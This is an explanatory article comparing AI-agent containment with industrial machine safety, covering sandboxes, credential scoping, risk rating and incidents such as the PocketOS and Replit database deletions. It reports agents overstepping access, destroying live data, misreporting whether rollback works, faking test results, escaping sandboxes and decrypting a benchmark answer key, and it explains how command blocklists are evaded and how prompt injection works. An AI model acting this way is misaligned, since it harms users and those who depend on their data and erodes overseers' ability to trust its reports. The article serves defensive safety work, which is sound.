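# Containing AI agents like hazardous machinery: sandboxes, human approval and the limits of the comparison

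## What AI agents do and why they are compared to dangerous machinery

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal someone has given it. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind that powers chatbots, and the tools are ordinary software, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment service. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and run cloud servers. An agent with these abilities can also delete the wrong files or pay the wrong account. Some engineers have argued that operators should treat an agent much as a factory treats a press or a power saw, by assuming that it can do harm and building a barrier before switching it on.

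Programmers argued for years over what the word "agent" covers. Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, gathered 211 definitions on Twitter before he settled on one: an agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The goal gives the loop a stopping point. Earlier that year, Willison (2025) quoted a blunter definition by the engineer Solomon Hykes, who called an agent "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop".

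### One coding task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a programmer's own computer, handles a small job. The programmer asks it to add an architecture diagram to README.md, the file that introduces a software project. The program surrounding the model, called the harness, puts this request at the end of a much longer text, the prompt. Before the request, the prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the folders the agent may write to and its network access, and the name of the current folder.

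The model produces more text from the prompt. In Bolin's example, the first output contains brief reasoning and a request to run a command that prints README.md. That request is a tool call, which is a single request by the agent to act, such as running a command, editing a file or calling an online service. The harness runs the command, adds the file's contents to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. More tool calls may follow, and a single turn can take hundreds. In the example, one of them writes the diagram into the file. The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call, only a message telling the user that the diagram is there. Bolin's imaginary user replies that the diagram lacks the bike shed, and the loop starts again with the whole history in the prompt.

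Through all these rounds the model produces only text, and the project changes only when the harness carries out a tool call. Marc Brooker makes the same point in his January 2026 post *Agent Safety is a Box*, writing that "the act of doing inference doesn't do anything", where inference means running a model. If the harness discarded every tool call, the user would be left with a chatbot. Text can also do damage by misleading readers, as Brooker acknowledges before turning to what agents do with tools.

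So there is one place where a check can stop a bad output from causing a bad result. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in their research survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, call it the agent-execution boundary. According to the survey, failure at this boundary begins when a system treats the model's output as ready to run, with nothing that could delay or block it.

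The contents of README.md enter the same prompt as the user's request, and the model has no wholly reliable way to tell the two apart. If a stranger has planted commands in the file, the agent may carry them out. Hiding instructions in material an agent reads, so that they divert it from its user's task, is called prompt injection. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub that passes every malware check but still loads a poisoned README into the prompt.

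Codex CLI runs shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files, the network and other programs. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself supplies, so tools that the user connects from other servers must enforce their own limits. The prompt describes the sandbox but does not enforce its restrictions.

### The vocabulary of machine safety

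Engineers who design presses, saws and robots work from an international standard, ISO 12100. The current text is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), which Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces unchanged as a national standard. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It also assumes that a hazard will sooner or later hurt someone if nobody protects against it.

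ISO 12100 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health. The 2010 edition excludes damage to property, so a wiped database would not count, but a new edition may change that. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells risk-assessment software, describes the third draft, which went out for public comment in August 2026. The draft adds a note that designers can use the standard's process for damage to property, and it brings the effects of AI on machine safety into the scope. For now, anyone who applies the standard's ideas to software agents has to extend "harm" to cover data, money and other people's systems.

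A guard is a physical barrier that keeps people away from a machine's dangerous parts. An interlock is a device that prevents the machine from running unless a safety condition is met, such as a gate being closed. When designers combine the two, opening the gate stops the machine, and closing it allows a restart but doesn't trigger it. An emergency stop is a function that a person can activate with a single action to avert a danger or reduce an existing one.

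Lockout/tagout protects workers while a machine is open for repair and someone may have a hand inside it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets out the procedure in *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*. The worker shuts the machine down, moves a breaker, valve or similar device to the position that physically cuts off the energy, and locks it there. The worker then releases any energy still stored in the machine and checks that it is de-energized. A push button does not qualify as such a device because it is part of the control circuit and does not itself block energy. A tag reading "Do Not Start" is only a warning, and employers must teach workers that tags do not physically restrain anything and can create a false sense of security. If a device can take a lock, the employer must use one unless the employer can demonstrate that tags protect workers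 equally well.

ISO 12100 also ranks the remedies. Designers must take three steps in a fixed order:

1. Remove the hazard, or reduce the risk, through the design of the machine itself.
2. Put guards and other protective devices around whatever danger remains.
3. Warn and instruct users about the risk that is left, including any training they need.

The Standards Malaysia text bases this order on experience. Safety built into the machine itself tends to last, whereas even a well-designed guard can fail or a worker can bypass it, and people do not always follow instructions. Only the first step can eliminate a hazard, and the standard forbids designers to substitute the third for the other two.

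These controls apply fairly directly to agents. Withholding the password to a company's live database removes a hazard by design, because the agent cannot use that password to erase the database. A sandbox is comparable to a machine guard, and a line in the prompt telling the agent to leave the database alone is comparable to a warning tag.

### The argument for the comparison

Different writers put the case in different terms, but most versions come down to three premises and a conclusion:

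1. Agents can do serious damage with the access people give them.
2. Nobody can fully predict what an agent will do.
3. Training lowers the chance of harm but puts no upper limit on it.
4. Therefore the limit has to come from outside the model.

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access was now routine. The company divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the blast radius, meaning the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the blast radius has grown because people give more capable agents more access. Agents have already escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026)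 recounts.

The second premise follows from why people use agents, which is to do tasks whose steps they can't write down in advance. If they could, they would write an ordinary program. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. It has also seen one identify the benchmark it was running on and then decrypt the answer key. Nobody had asked the models to do either. In the company's experience, more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding ways to complete a task that nobody thought to forbid.

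Measurements support the third premise. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) states that because LLMs are probabilistic, training can make an unsafe action less likely but can never rule it out. On a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks that Anthropic cites, attackers succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken. That is a strong defence, but attackers who could adapt and try 100 times still succeeded 5 to 6% of the time.

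A second model set to watch the first can also fail. Anthropic's automatic reviewer of agent commands catches about 83% of overeager actions, which are harmful steps an agent takes to finish its task beyond what the user authorised, and the other 17% go ahead. Newer models will presumably do better on both measures, but the comparison with dangerous machinery requires only that some failures still happen and that a single one can do great damage.

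This is a case for containment, which means limiting what an agent can reach or change and enforcing those limits from outside the model. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Lisa Brown Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft did this with an agent that maintains cloud services, moving control out of the model and into the software that runs it. Microsoft argues that a prompt can tell an agent what to do but can't ensure that it complies, and that an agent can bypass any control within its reach with a single tool call. The control therefore has to sit outside everything the agent can alter, not just outside the model.

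The argument for containment assumes that the outer barrier is more dependable than the model inside it, which is plausible for a short fixed rule but less so for a large piece of new software. It also assumes that the agent can do its job under tight limits. An agent meant to delete old files, for example, is useless if the barrier stops it from deleting files.

ISO 12100 is also awkward to apply to agents. It ranks safety measures built into a machine above safeguards added around it, because built-in measures tend to remain effective. Training a model to behave well looks like a built-in measure, so the standard, read literally, would put training first and the sandbox second, the reverse of what advocates of containment recommend. By the third premise, however, training cannot be guaranteed to remain effective. Withholding access can, so if the ranking applies to agents at all, measures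 such as never giving the agent a password belong at the top.

### Brooker's box

Brooker, who works on agent safety and policy at the cloud-computing company Amazon Web Services, makes his version of the argument without mentioning factories. He wants a box around the agent, a "strong, deterministic, exact" layer of control that limits which tools the agent can call and what it can do with them. "Deterministic" is the most important word here, because a deterministic rule gives the same answer to the same request every time, whatever text has got into the prompt.

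Brooker puts the box outside the agent because limits inside it force a trade-off between flexibility and predictability. Older automated workflows are cheap and predictable, but one change in a data format can leave them stuck. Agents are useful because they can get past such surprises without a person having planned for every case. Constraining the model's reasoning through training or careful prompting leaves less reason to use an agent, while giving it more freedom to find its own solution makes it harder to prove anything about what it will do. Brooker still values prompting and training because they raise the success rate and lower the cost, but he doesn't think they are enough for safety.

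The box lets operators constrain an agent's actions without trying to control its reasoning. In the cloud version Brooker describes, the agent's loop runs in an isolated environment whose network rules let it send data only to a gateway. The gateway holds the tools and checks each call against written policy, such as a cap on refunds. Operators can then state the largest refund the agent could issue, even if they know nothing about the latest prompt-injection technique.

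This is a better argument than a complaint about the quality of present models because it still applies when the models improve. More capable agents are more flexible, and flexibility is what makes them difficult to contain. But the box limits only what its policy covers, so a refund under the cap can still go to the wrong customer. Brooker adds in a footnote that the tools themselves must not let an agent produce side effects that the tools' makers never intended, though he thinks most cloud services already meet this condition because they were built to withstand hostile clients. He also has a commercial interest, since the environment and gateway in his example are Amazon's.

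In *Music To Build Agents By*, Brooker (2026) recommends Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice to readers who want to think about agent policy. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop.

### Power tools and machine tools

The most literal use of the comparison comes from GitHub Next, a research group at GitHub. In *Agents are power tools*, Peli de Halleux likens an agent to a chainsaw, which is fast, strong and dangerous when used carelessly. He advises learning where the agent fails and fitting the right safeguards, without fearing it or pretending it is a person.

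De Halleux compares an agent to a chainsaw, and an Agentic Workflow, GitHub's name for an automated job with an agent inside it, to the stationary saw in a mill, whose setup and cutting path someone has fixed in advance. The next level up is a production line, where work passes from tool to tool and people decide when to step in. He wants companies to use Agentic Workflows in production, arguing that raw capability is worth little there unless it is also repeatable and open to inspection.

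*The Deterministic/Probabilistic Boundary*, a chapter on the design of such systems, illustrates how the two saws differ in software. It starts from a failure in which the agent held the credential (a password, key or token that gives access to a system) for writing to a live service. The model proposed a change and the system made it, with no fixed code in between that could have refused it. In the repaired design, the model only drafts the text of the change. Separate code checks the draft against a set format, looks up the customer's name in an official list and then makes the change with a credential the agent never holds.

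The mill saw comparison still makes these workflows seem more predictable than they are. Microsoft's *Safe Agentic Automation*, their project page, describes instructions written in ordinary language and automation that makes decisions. The workflows therefore have a fixed structure, but much of what happens within it can vary. De Halleux is also not a neutral source, because he created GitHub Agentic Workflows, as WeAreDevelopers' *Peli de Halleux* notes.

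His case against treating agents as colleagues is practical. He argues that people who think of an agent as a teammate end up working on its personality and trusting their intuitions about it, while people who think of it as a power tool ask where to constrain it and where to review its output. He offers no data for this, though the claim could be tested. Willison gives a firmer reason, which is that human staff can answer for what they do and learn from their mistakes, while putting an AI agent on a performance improvement plan makes no sense. Employers rely on that accountability when they give new employees broad access and trust them not to abuse it, so an agent's access has to be safe without it.

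### Two separate claims

People who compare AI agents to machinery usually make two claims without distinguishing them. The first is that agents do harm in the way machines do. The second is that guards, interlocks, stops and lockouts, or software versions of them, work on agents.

Writers who compare AI agents to dangerous machines have different dangers in mind, depending on the machine they choose. De Halleux compares them to a chainsaw, which hurts people when it is handled carelessly. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard describes a proposal by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali that treats advanced AI as something that might go rogue. Their design, Guillotine, would hold a powerful model behind hardware barriers with no outside network connection, and the center likens it to the containment structure of a nuclear power plant. Critics of the whole comparison object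 that a saw doesn't look for ways around its safety guard, as an AI agent might.

The remedy claim can hold even if the danger claim is wrong. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), for example, an agent operates a machine that builds mirrors by depositing very thin layers of material. The agent has no safety logic of its own. Its calls run through the same software as the operators' control panels, so an interlock that blocks an action from a panel blocks the same action from the agent. The interlock would work the same way whether the agent resembled a machine, a person or neither. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) advises laboratories to build the protection into the tools and not to rely on the agent to enforce physical limits.

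Even there, the interlocks cover only part of the risk. They protect the machine but contain no model of the coating process, so project policy still sets the limits on layer thickness and running time and requires a person to authorise a new pair of materials. The team had not tested the safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it.

In other cases, the danger is real but the usual remedy is unavailable. No guard can cover the part of a chainsaw that does the cutting, so its users depend heavily on training and protective clothing. An agent whose job requires wide access to a company's files presents much the same problem.

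## Listing the damage an agent could do

An engineer assessing a press identifies its hazards before choosing a guard. The equivalent first step with an agent is to list everything it can reach. This obviously includes what its operator connected on purpose, such as a project folder, a command line and a few online services. Indirect access is easier to miss. For example, a command line that can read the whole disk can also read any credential saved there, and each credential opens another system.

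For each kind of access an agent has, the list records the worst result that access allows, who would bear it, and whether anyone could undo it. Suppose a coding agent can write to a test database and read the company's support inbox. At worst, a developer would have to spend an afternoon rebuilding the database. Read-only access to the inbox could do more harm if the agent can also reach the internet, because the agent could then disclose customers' messages and nobody could take them back.

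The list should include each credential's actual permissions, regardless of what its owner created it for. That distinction mattered a great deal to PocketOS, a small company that provides reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software to car-rental firms.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's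 hosting company, Railway.

The agent needed a token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he did not know it could also delete volumes. One request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, deleted the live data and its attached backups in nine seconds.

Later retellings disagree about the details. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) wrote that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) called Cursor a Railway product, though the two companies are separate. The first-hand statements settle both points, since Crane describes a Railway token and a Railway volume, and so does Abdelwahab in Railway's account of the incident, *Your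 AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been narrower. Crane wrote that every Railway token in effect gives full control. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and says that PocketOS's token had account-wide access, the broadest kind. He concedes that Railway's process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Both men may be largely right, because narrower tokens existed but were limited only in where they worked. The scopes Abdelwahab lists don't restrict what a token can do there, so a project token for the live system might still have been able to delete its storage.

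More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything, and PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup. By that Sunday, Railway had restored the data from its own copies. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch, and Crane confirmed the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

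Meanwhile, people arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Most of the people harmed had no part in the decision to use an agent.

A list made the day before could have covered all this in one line. The token was meant for managing domains, its permissions covered everything in the account, and the worst possible result was the loss of the live database and its backups. PocketOS could not reverse that on its own. Crane wrote that he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do, which is a strong reason to make such a list.

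### The Replit deletion

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit had destroyed live data without having to look for a credential. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that it wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change the live system. The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the database, but in posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the rollback did work.

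The two agents got their access in different ways. PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody had meant it to have, whereas Replit's platform let an agent doing development work reach the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible", and the company began separating development and production databases automatically. Asking which databases the agent could write to would have exposed the problem at Replit, which a search for stray credentials would have missed.

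Written rules failed in both cases. The freeze did not block any actions, and PocketOS's agent had instructions not to run destructive commands. In the terms of the lockout rules, both were warning tags used without locks.

Both agents produced apologies afterwards. Crane quotes his agent's apology at length and treats it as a confession. It is weaker evidence than that, because a model explains its past conduct the same way it writes anything else, by continuing the text in its prompt. The Replit agent's statement about the rollback was wrong. Whoever fills in the "can it be undone" column should therefore try restoring something rather than ask the agent.

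Neither company lost its data for good, but others have fared worse. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a finished season that could not air. Agents often do this kind of damage quickly. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported on an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### What collections of incidents can show

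Cyera, a data security vendor, has tried to gather such cases systematically. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) starts with 7,246 publicly reported records dated between September 2023 and May 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database, trackers run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), safety research, the security press and community threads about failures. Halamish and Tokarev used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out the relevant ones and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. That left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system did direct harm with no outside attacker involved.

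Halamish and Tokarev sort their cases into three groups:

| Group | Cases |
|---|---|
| Poor access control, bypassed safeguards or excessive privileges | 59 |
| Exposure of data and secrets | 22 |
| Real-world damage | 137 |

The last group includes 65 deletions, 30 disruptions of services or physical systems, 23 silent corruptions of data and 19 financial losses. The three groups total 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and the published account does not explain the difference.

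The collection is useful for making a list because it includes kinds of damage that are easy to forget. One user reported that an agent told to close a single cryptocurrency position moved nearly the whole balance, about 1,446 dollar-pegged tokens, into another trading account. Other agents fabricated records or reported passing tests even though the code was broken. Hidden damage like this can be worse than a deletion, because nobody knows there is anything to restore.

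The individual entries need checking, though. The collection includes robotaxis and a customer database left publicly accessible, neither of which is much use to an operator trying to understand a coding agent. Some cases rest on a single user's complaint on GitHub. Three entries involve runaway bills of exactly $47,000, so they may be the same story counted three times. Halamish and Tokarev also state that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, contrary to Railway's account. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) likewise reports "significant data loss".

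Even a perfect set of public reports could not show how often agents do damage, because it would not include how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed without incident. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Cases could rise this way even if each agent had become safer, as long as the number in use grew faster. Halamish and Tokarev also expect that companies never notice many leaks and permission failures, or don't disclose them.

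Other counts differ because they cover different things. Channel Dive, a trade publication, counted at least nine documented cases of agents wiping data, deleting databases or destroying live systems since the previous year. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled for an assessment of frontier AI companies, lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's safety reports on its own models, so the total depends partly on how much one company chose to publish.

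Surveys can at least show what share of organisations have had a problem. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations had experienced scope violations by AI agents. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey. The 53% figure cannot be converted into a rate per task, because a firm with one violation in a million tasks counts the same as a firm with one every day.

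### Why agents take dangerous actions

Nobody has reliable figures for how often agents take dangerous actions, so an assessor has to judge the likelihood partly from the causes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the company's automatic command reviewer, gives four reasons why an agent might take such an action.

The first risk is overeagerness, where the agent goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. Overeagerness is hard to catch because the agent's actions look like ordinary problem-solving.

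An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how much its action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. In another case from the log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic does not give a cause for this case, but "honest mistake" fits it best.

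The PocketOS deletion seems to combine overeager behaviour with an honest mistake. The agent used a credential it happened to find, which is Anthropic's own example of overeager behaviour. If the agent's later explanation is accurate, it also wrongly assumed that the volume belonged only to the staging environment. An assessor can look for stray credentials, which can lead to the overeager behaviour, and for live and test systems that share names, storage or accounts, which can lead to the mistake.

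With prompt injection, an attacker chooses the agent's action. If an agent reads material from strangers, an assessor should therefore treat damage on the list as realistic even if no helpful agent would cause it by accident.

Anthropic's fourth cause is a misaligned model pursuing a goal of its own. The company wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it. Some cases are hard to assign to one cause. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 of the 44 cases involved both overreach and some deception. An agent that conceals an unauthorised step has gone beyond overeagerness, even if it was only trying to finish the job. None of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the logs.

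### Rating three powers of one agent

A long list needs priorities, and machine designers have a simple tool for setting them. ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023) covers the parts of a control system that perform safety functions, such as the interlock on a press's gate. An annex contains a risk graph for working out how reliable each function must be in a particular application, which the standard does not specify. Designers can use the graph unless the standard for their type of machine already sets a level, according to DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers.

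The graph has three parameters with two values each, which SICK's *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)*, a guide from a sensor manufacturer, defines as follows:

- Severity is S1 for a slight, normally reversible injury and S2 for a serious, normally irreversible one or death.
- Exposure is F1 if it is rare or short and F2 if it is frequent or long.
- Avoidance is P1 if people can avoid the hazard or limit the harm under specific conditions, and P2 if they scarcely can.

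The answers determine the required performance level, from a, the least demanding, to e. S1 starts at a and S2 at c, and F2 and P2 each raise the level by one step. A safety function at level a may fail dangerously about once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours of operation, and one at level e less than once in 10 million hours. APEM, a maker of industrial switches and joysticks, advises designers to rate each function separately, using realistic worst-case conditions.

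The standard is about injury to people, so applying this graph to software is only an illustration. In the table below, severity means whether anyone can reverse the damage, exposure means how long the agent can reach the data or tool, and avoidance means whether someone could step in before the harm is complete. The imaginary agent writes code all day, holds a permanent credential for cloud storage and sends customers a notice once a month.

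| Power | Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing version-controlled files | S1: earlier versions remain | F2: all day | P1: a reviewer can reject the change | b |
| Deleting cloud storage | S2: the data may be gone for good | F2: the credential is always there | P2: deletion takes seconds | e |
| Emailing customers | S2: nobody can take back leaked data | F1: mail access lasts only for the monthly notice | P2: nobody can recall a sent message | d |

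The rating for file edits assumes that the agent cannot erase the version history and that its changes do not go live automatically. Without those conditions, a rating of b is too low.

An agent that rarely needs to delete storage should not be rated F1 for exposure if the credential that allows deletion stays within its reach. PocketOS's agent did not need to delete anything, but it could still reach the token. If the operator issues the credential for one job and withdraws it afterwards, exposure falls to F1 and the level to d. Also adding a 48-hour delay before deletion, as Railway has since done in its API, gives people time to intervene and lowers the level to c.

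The email rating depends on which mistake the assessor imagines. A wrong date can be corrected with a second message, so the severity is S1 and the level is b. If the email sends one customer's records to the entire mailing list, the severity is S2 and the level is d. The method calls for a realistic worst case, so d is the better answer, but two careful assessors could easily end up two levels apart.

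The graph also leaves out information that the list contains. It has only two grades of severity, so permanently losing one archived folder counts the same as losing every customer's bookings, and it does not show who bears the loss. No one can assign level e to a confirmation prompt or a software filter the way an engineer assigns it to a tested circuit, because there are no comparable failure rates. For an agent, the letters can help people decide which power to deal with first, but people cannot use them to certify that a safeguard is good enough.

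### Harm without a broken part

Rating an agent's powers one at a time can miss the harm they make possible together. An operator might reasonably let an agent read customer records and also let it send email, without noticing that the agent could then leak the records. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) discusses this kind of problem as "mosaic actions", steps that look harmless but add up to a harmful result. In one of its examples, an autonomous vehicle violates a ban on targeting civilians by carrying out "look" and "shoot" as separate actions.

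Bellay and colleagues take their remedy from the study of human error. One approach in that field is to attribute an accident to a person's failings and respond with training or discipline. Another is to accept that people will make mistakes and change the system around them so that the mistakes do less harm. They argue that most AI safety work resembles the first approach because it tries to correct the model, and they want more attention to the connections between the agent and everything else. Their short position paper has no experiments, so it offers a way of looking at the problem but doesn't measure how well that works.

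System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, turns this outlook into a procedure. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that the method treats accidents as the result of inadequate control and not as chains of component failures. A rough version for PocketOS would go as follows:

1. The analyst names the losses to prevent, such as rental firms losing their bookings. The next task is to find the hazards, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines as states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard is that the live data disappears and PocketOS has no recent copy it can restore.
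2. The analyst draws who or what controls what. Controllers can be people, teams, programs or AI agents, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes. Here Crane's company instructs the agent, the agent sends requests to Railway's API, and the API controls the storage.
3. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to fail to give it, to give it at the wrong time or to let it run for the wrong length of time. Deleting a volume is dangerous while a live service is using it.
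4. The analyst works out how that could come about and writes a constraint to prevent it, for example that no single request may put live data beyond the customer's power to restore.

Apart from the agent, almost everything at PocketOS worked as designed. The token was valid, and the API carried out the authenticated request as it would for any script. Deleting a volume also deleted its attached backups, as Railway's documentation said it would. Railway had a 48-hour delay on deletions, but only for those people made through the dashboard. Someone checking each part against its specification might well have passed them all.

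Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. An analyst using STPA doesn't have to choose between these accounts. A narrower token, a delay in the API or an agent that stopped to ask would each have stopped the sequence, and the analysis would include all three.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies STPA to a class of AI tools that help engineers carry out safety analyses, acknowledges that the method takes a lot of work. One hazard it found was a report being emailed before validation errors were resolved. This can happen even when the email function works perfectly, because the fault is the missing connection between validation and sending.

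### Removing the hazard

Once the list exists, the operator can follow the order of remedies in ISO 12100, which starts with removing the hazard. For an operator, that usually means withholding access. PocketOS could have kept the token off the machine. An agent that only answers questions about a database needs only permission to read, and Anthropic observes that companies can deploy such an agent far more broadly than one that writes to live systems. The best powers to withhold are those with a high rating that the agent seldom needs. Deleting cloud storage rates e in the example, and a person could do it on the few occasions it is needed.

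The other way to remove the hazard is not to deploy the agent or the model inside it. Anthropic did something close to this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. In the system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, Anthropic said it had decided not to make the model generally available because of the large increase in capabilities. The model's skill at finding security flaws was a particular concern. Anthropic wrote on its page about Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme, that Mythos Preview had already identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure. The company later described the model's blast radius as too high to ship at the time.

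A customer's list of permissions could not have removed this hazard. The danger was largely that any user, including a malicious one, might use the model against other people's systems, so the developer had to make the decision.

The removal was also partial, since participants in Project Glasswing could use the model, and it was meant to be temporary. In the announcement Willison quotes, Anthropic wrote that it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of this class at scale, but first needed safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Willison found the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

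The delay lasted less than three months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June 2026. It came with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities. In the terms of ISO 12100, Anthropic had moved from the first step, removing the hazard, to the second, putting a guard around it. Anthropic explains the general tendency towards release by arguing that as agents take on work that once needed a person or a whole team, the benefits lost by not deploying them grow until they outweigh the risk, provided the company can make the product safe.

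## Choosing how strongly to isolate the agent

Once an agent's unnecessary powers have been removed, the next step in ISO 12100's order is to put a guard around the access that remains. Software barriers differ mainly in how much of the computer the agent's commands share with everything else on it. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs send it requests, called system calls, to open files, use the network or start other programs. Code that exploits a flaw in the kernel may be able to take over the host, the computer the agent runs on.

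### Checks inside the application

The weakest barrier is a check in the harness around the model. Before running a tool call, the harness compares the command with a list of permitted or forbidden commands. The check takes almost no time and needs no extra software, but somebody has to keep the list up to date. A command that passes runs with the user's full access.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why such a check isn't enough. The harness can inspect a command before it starts, but if that command starts another program, the harness can't see or control what the second program does. Suppose the list permits an agent to run a project's tests, and one test that the agent wrote mistakenly deletes a folder outside the project. The harness approved the command to run the tests but never examined the code that deleted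 the folder. Coding agents often run into this gap because their job is to write code and run it. Attackers exploit it by getting a permitted tool to start a forbidden one.

Hostile code can evade even a long list of forbidden programs by renaming one of them or doing the same work without it. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, present a sandbox that can show its operator the full text of each command, but for this reason they recommend using that text only as a signal.

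OpenAI found a similar weakness when it built a Windows sandbox for Codex. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a first prototype that did not ask for administrator rights. It tried to block network access by changing settings so that common developer tools would fail to connect, but a program that ignored those settings could still connect. Wiesen judged the block "advisory", and OpenAI replaced it with a firewall rule, even though setting up the rule requires an administrator's permission.

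NVIDIA's guidance is to enforce limits in the operating system, where they apply to every program in the sandbox however it started. It requires three controls: restricting network access, blocking writes outside the workspace (the agent's project folder), and blocking writes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are. These controls should make a list of forbidden commands redundant, though the list may still help if the sandbox is misconfigured.

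### Operating-system sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

In an operating-system sandbox, the kernel runs a command with reduced rights, and every program the command starts inherits the same limits. macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt, which applies a profile of permitted files and connections. On Linux, developers combine several tools. Bubblewrap gives a command its own restricted view of the computer's files and network, Landlock limits which folders and network ports a program may use, and seccomp blocks selected system calls. Sandboxing adds milliseconds of delay, but the commands still share the host's kernel and any files the rules leave open.

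Most of the upkeep comes from tools that stop working. Anthropic lists Docker, the container software, as incompatible with the sandbox in its coding agent, Claude Code. Most database clients can't connect from inside the sandbox. Users can exempt a command, but it then runs with their full access. On some Linux systems, an administrator must change a security setting before bubblewrap will start.

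A container gives a program its own file system and its own view of running programs and the network. It still uses the host's kernel, so a container does not automatically isolate an agent better than an operating-system sandbox does. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the strength of containers as "setup dependent". Its hardened example removes special privileges, makes the container's own file system read-only, disconnects the network, and caps memory and the number of running programs. Someone has to maintain those options and the image, which is the packaged set of files the container starts from.

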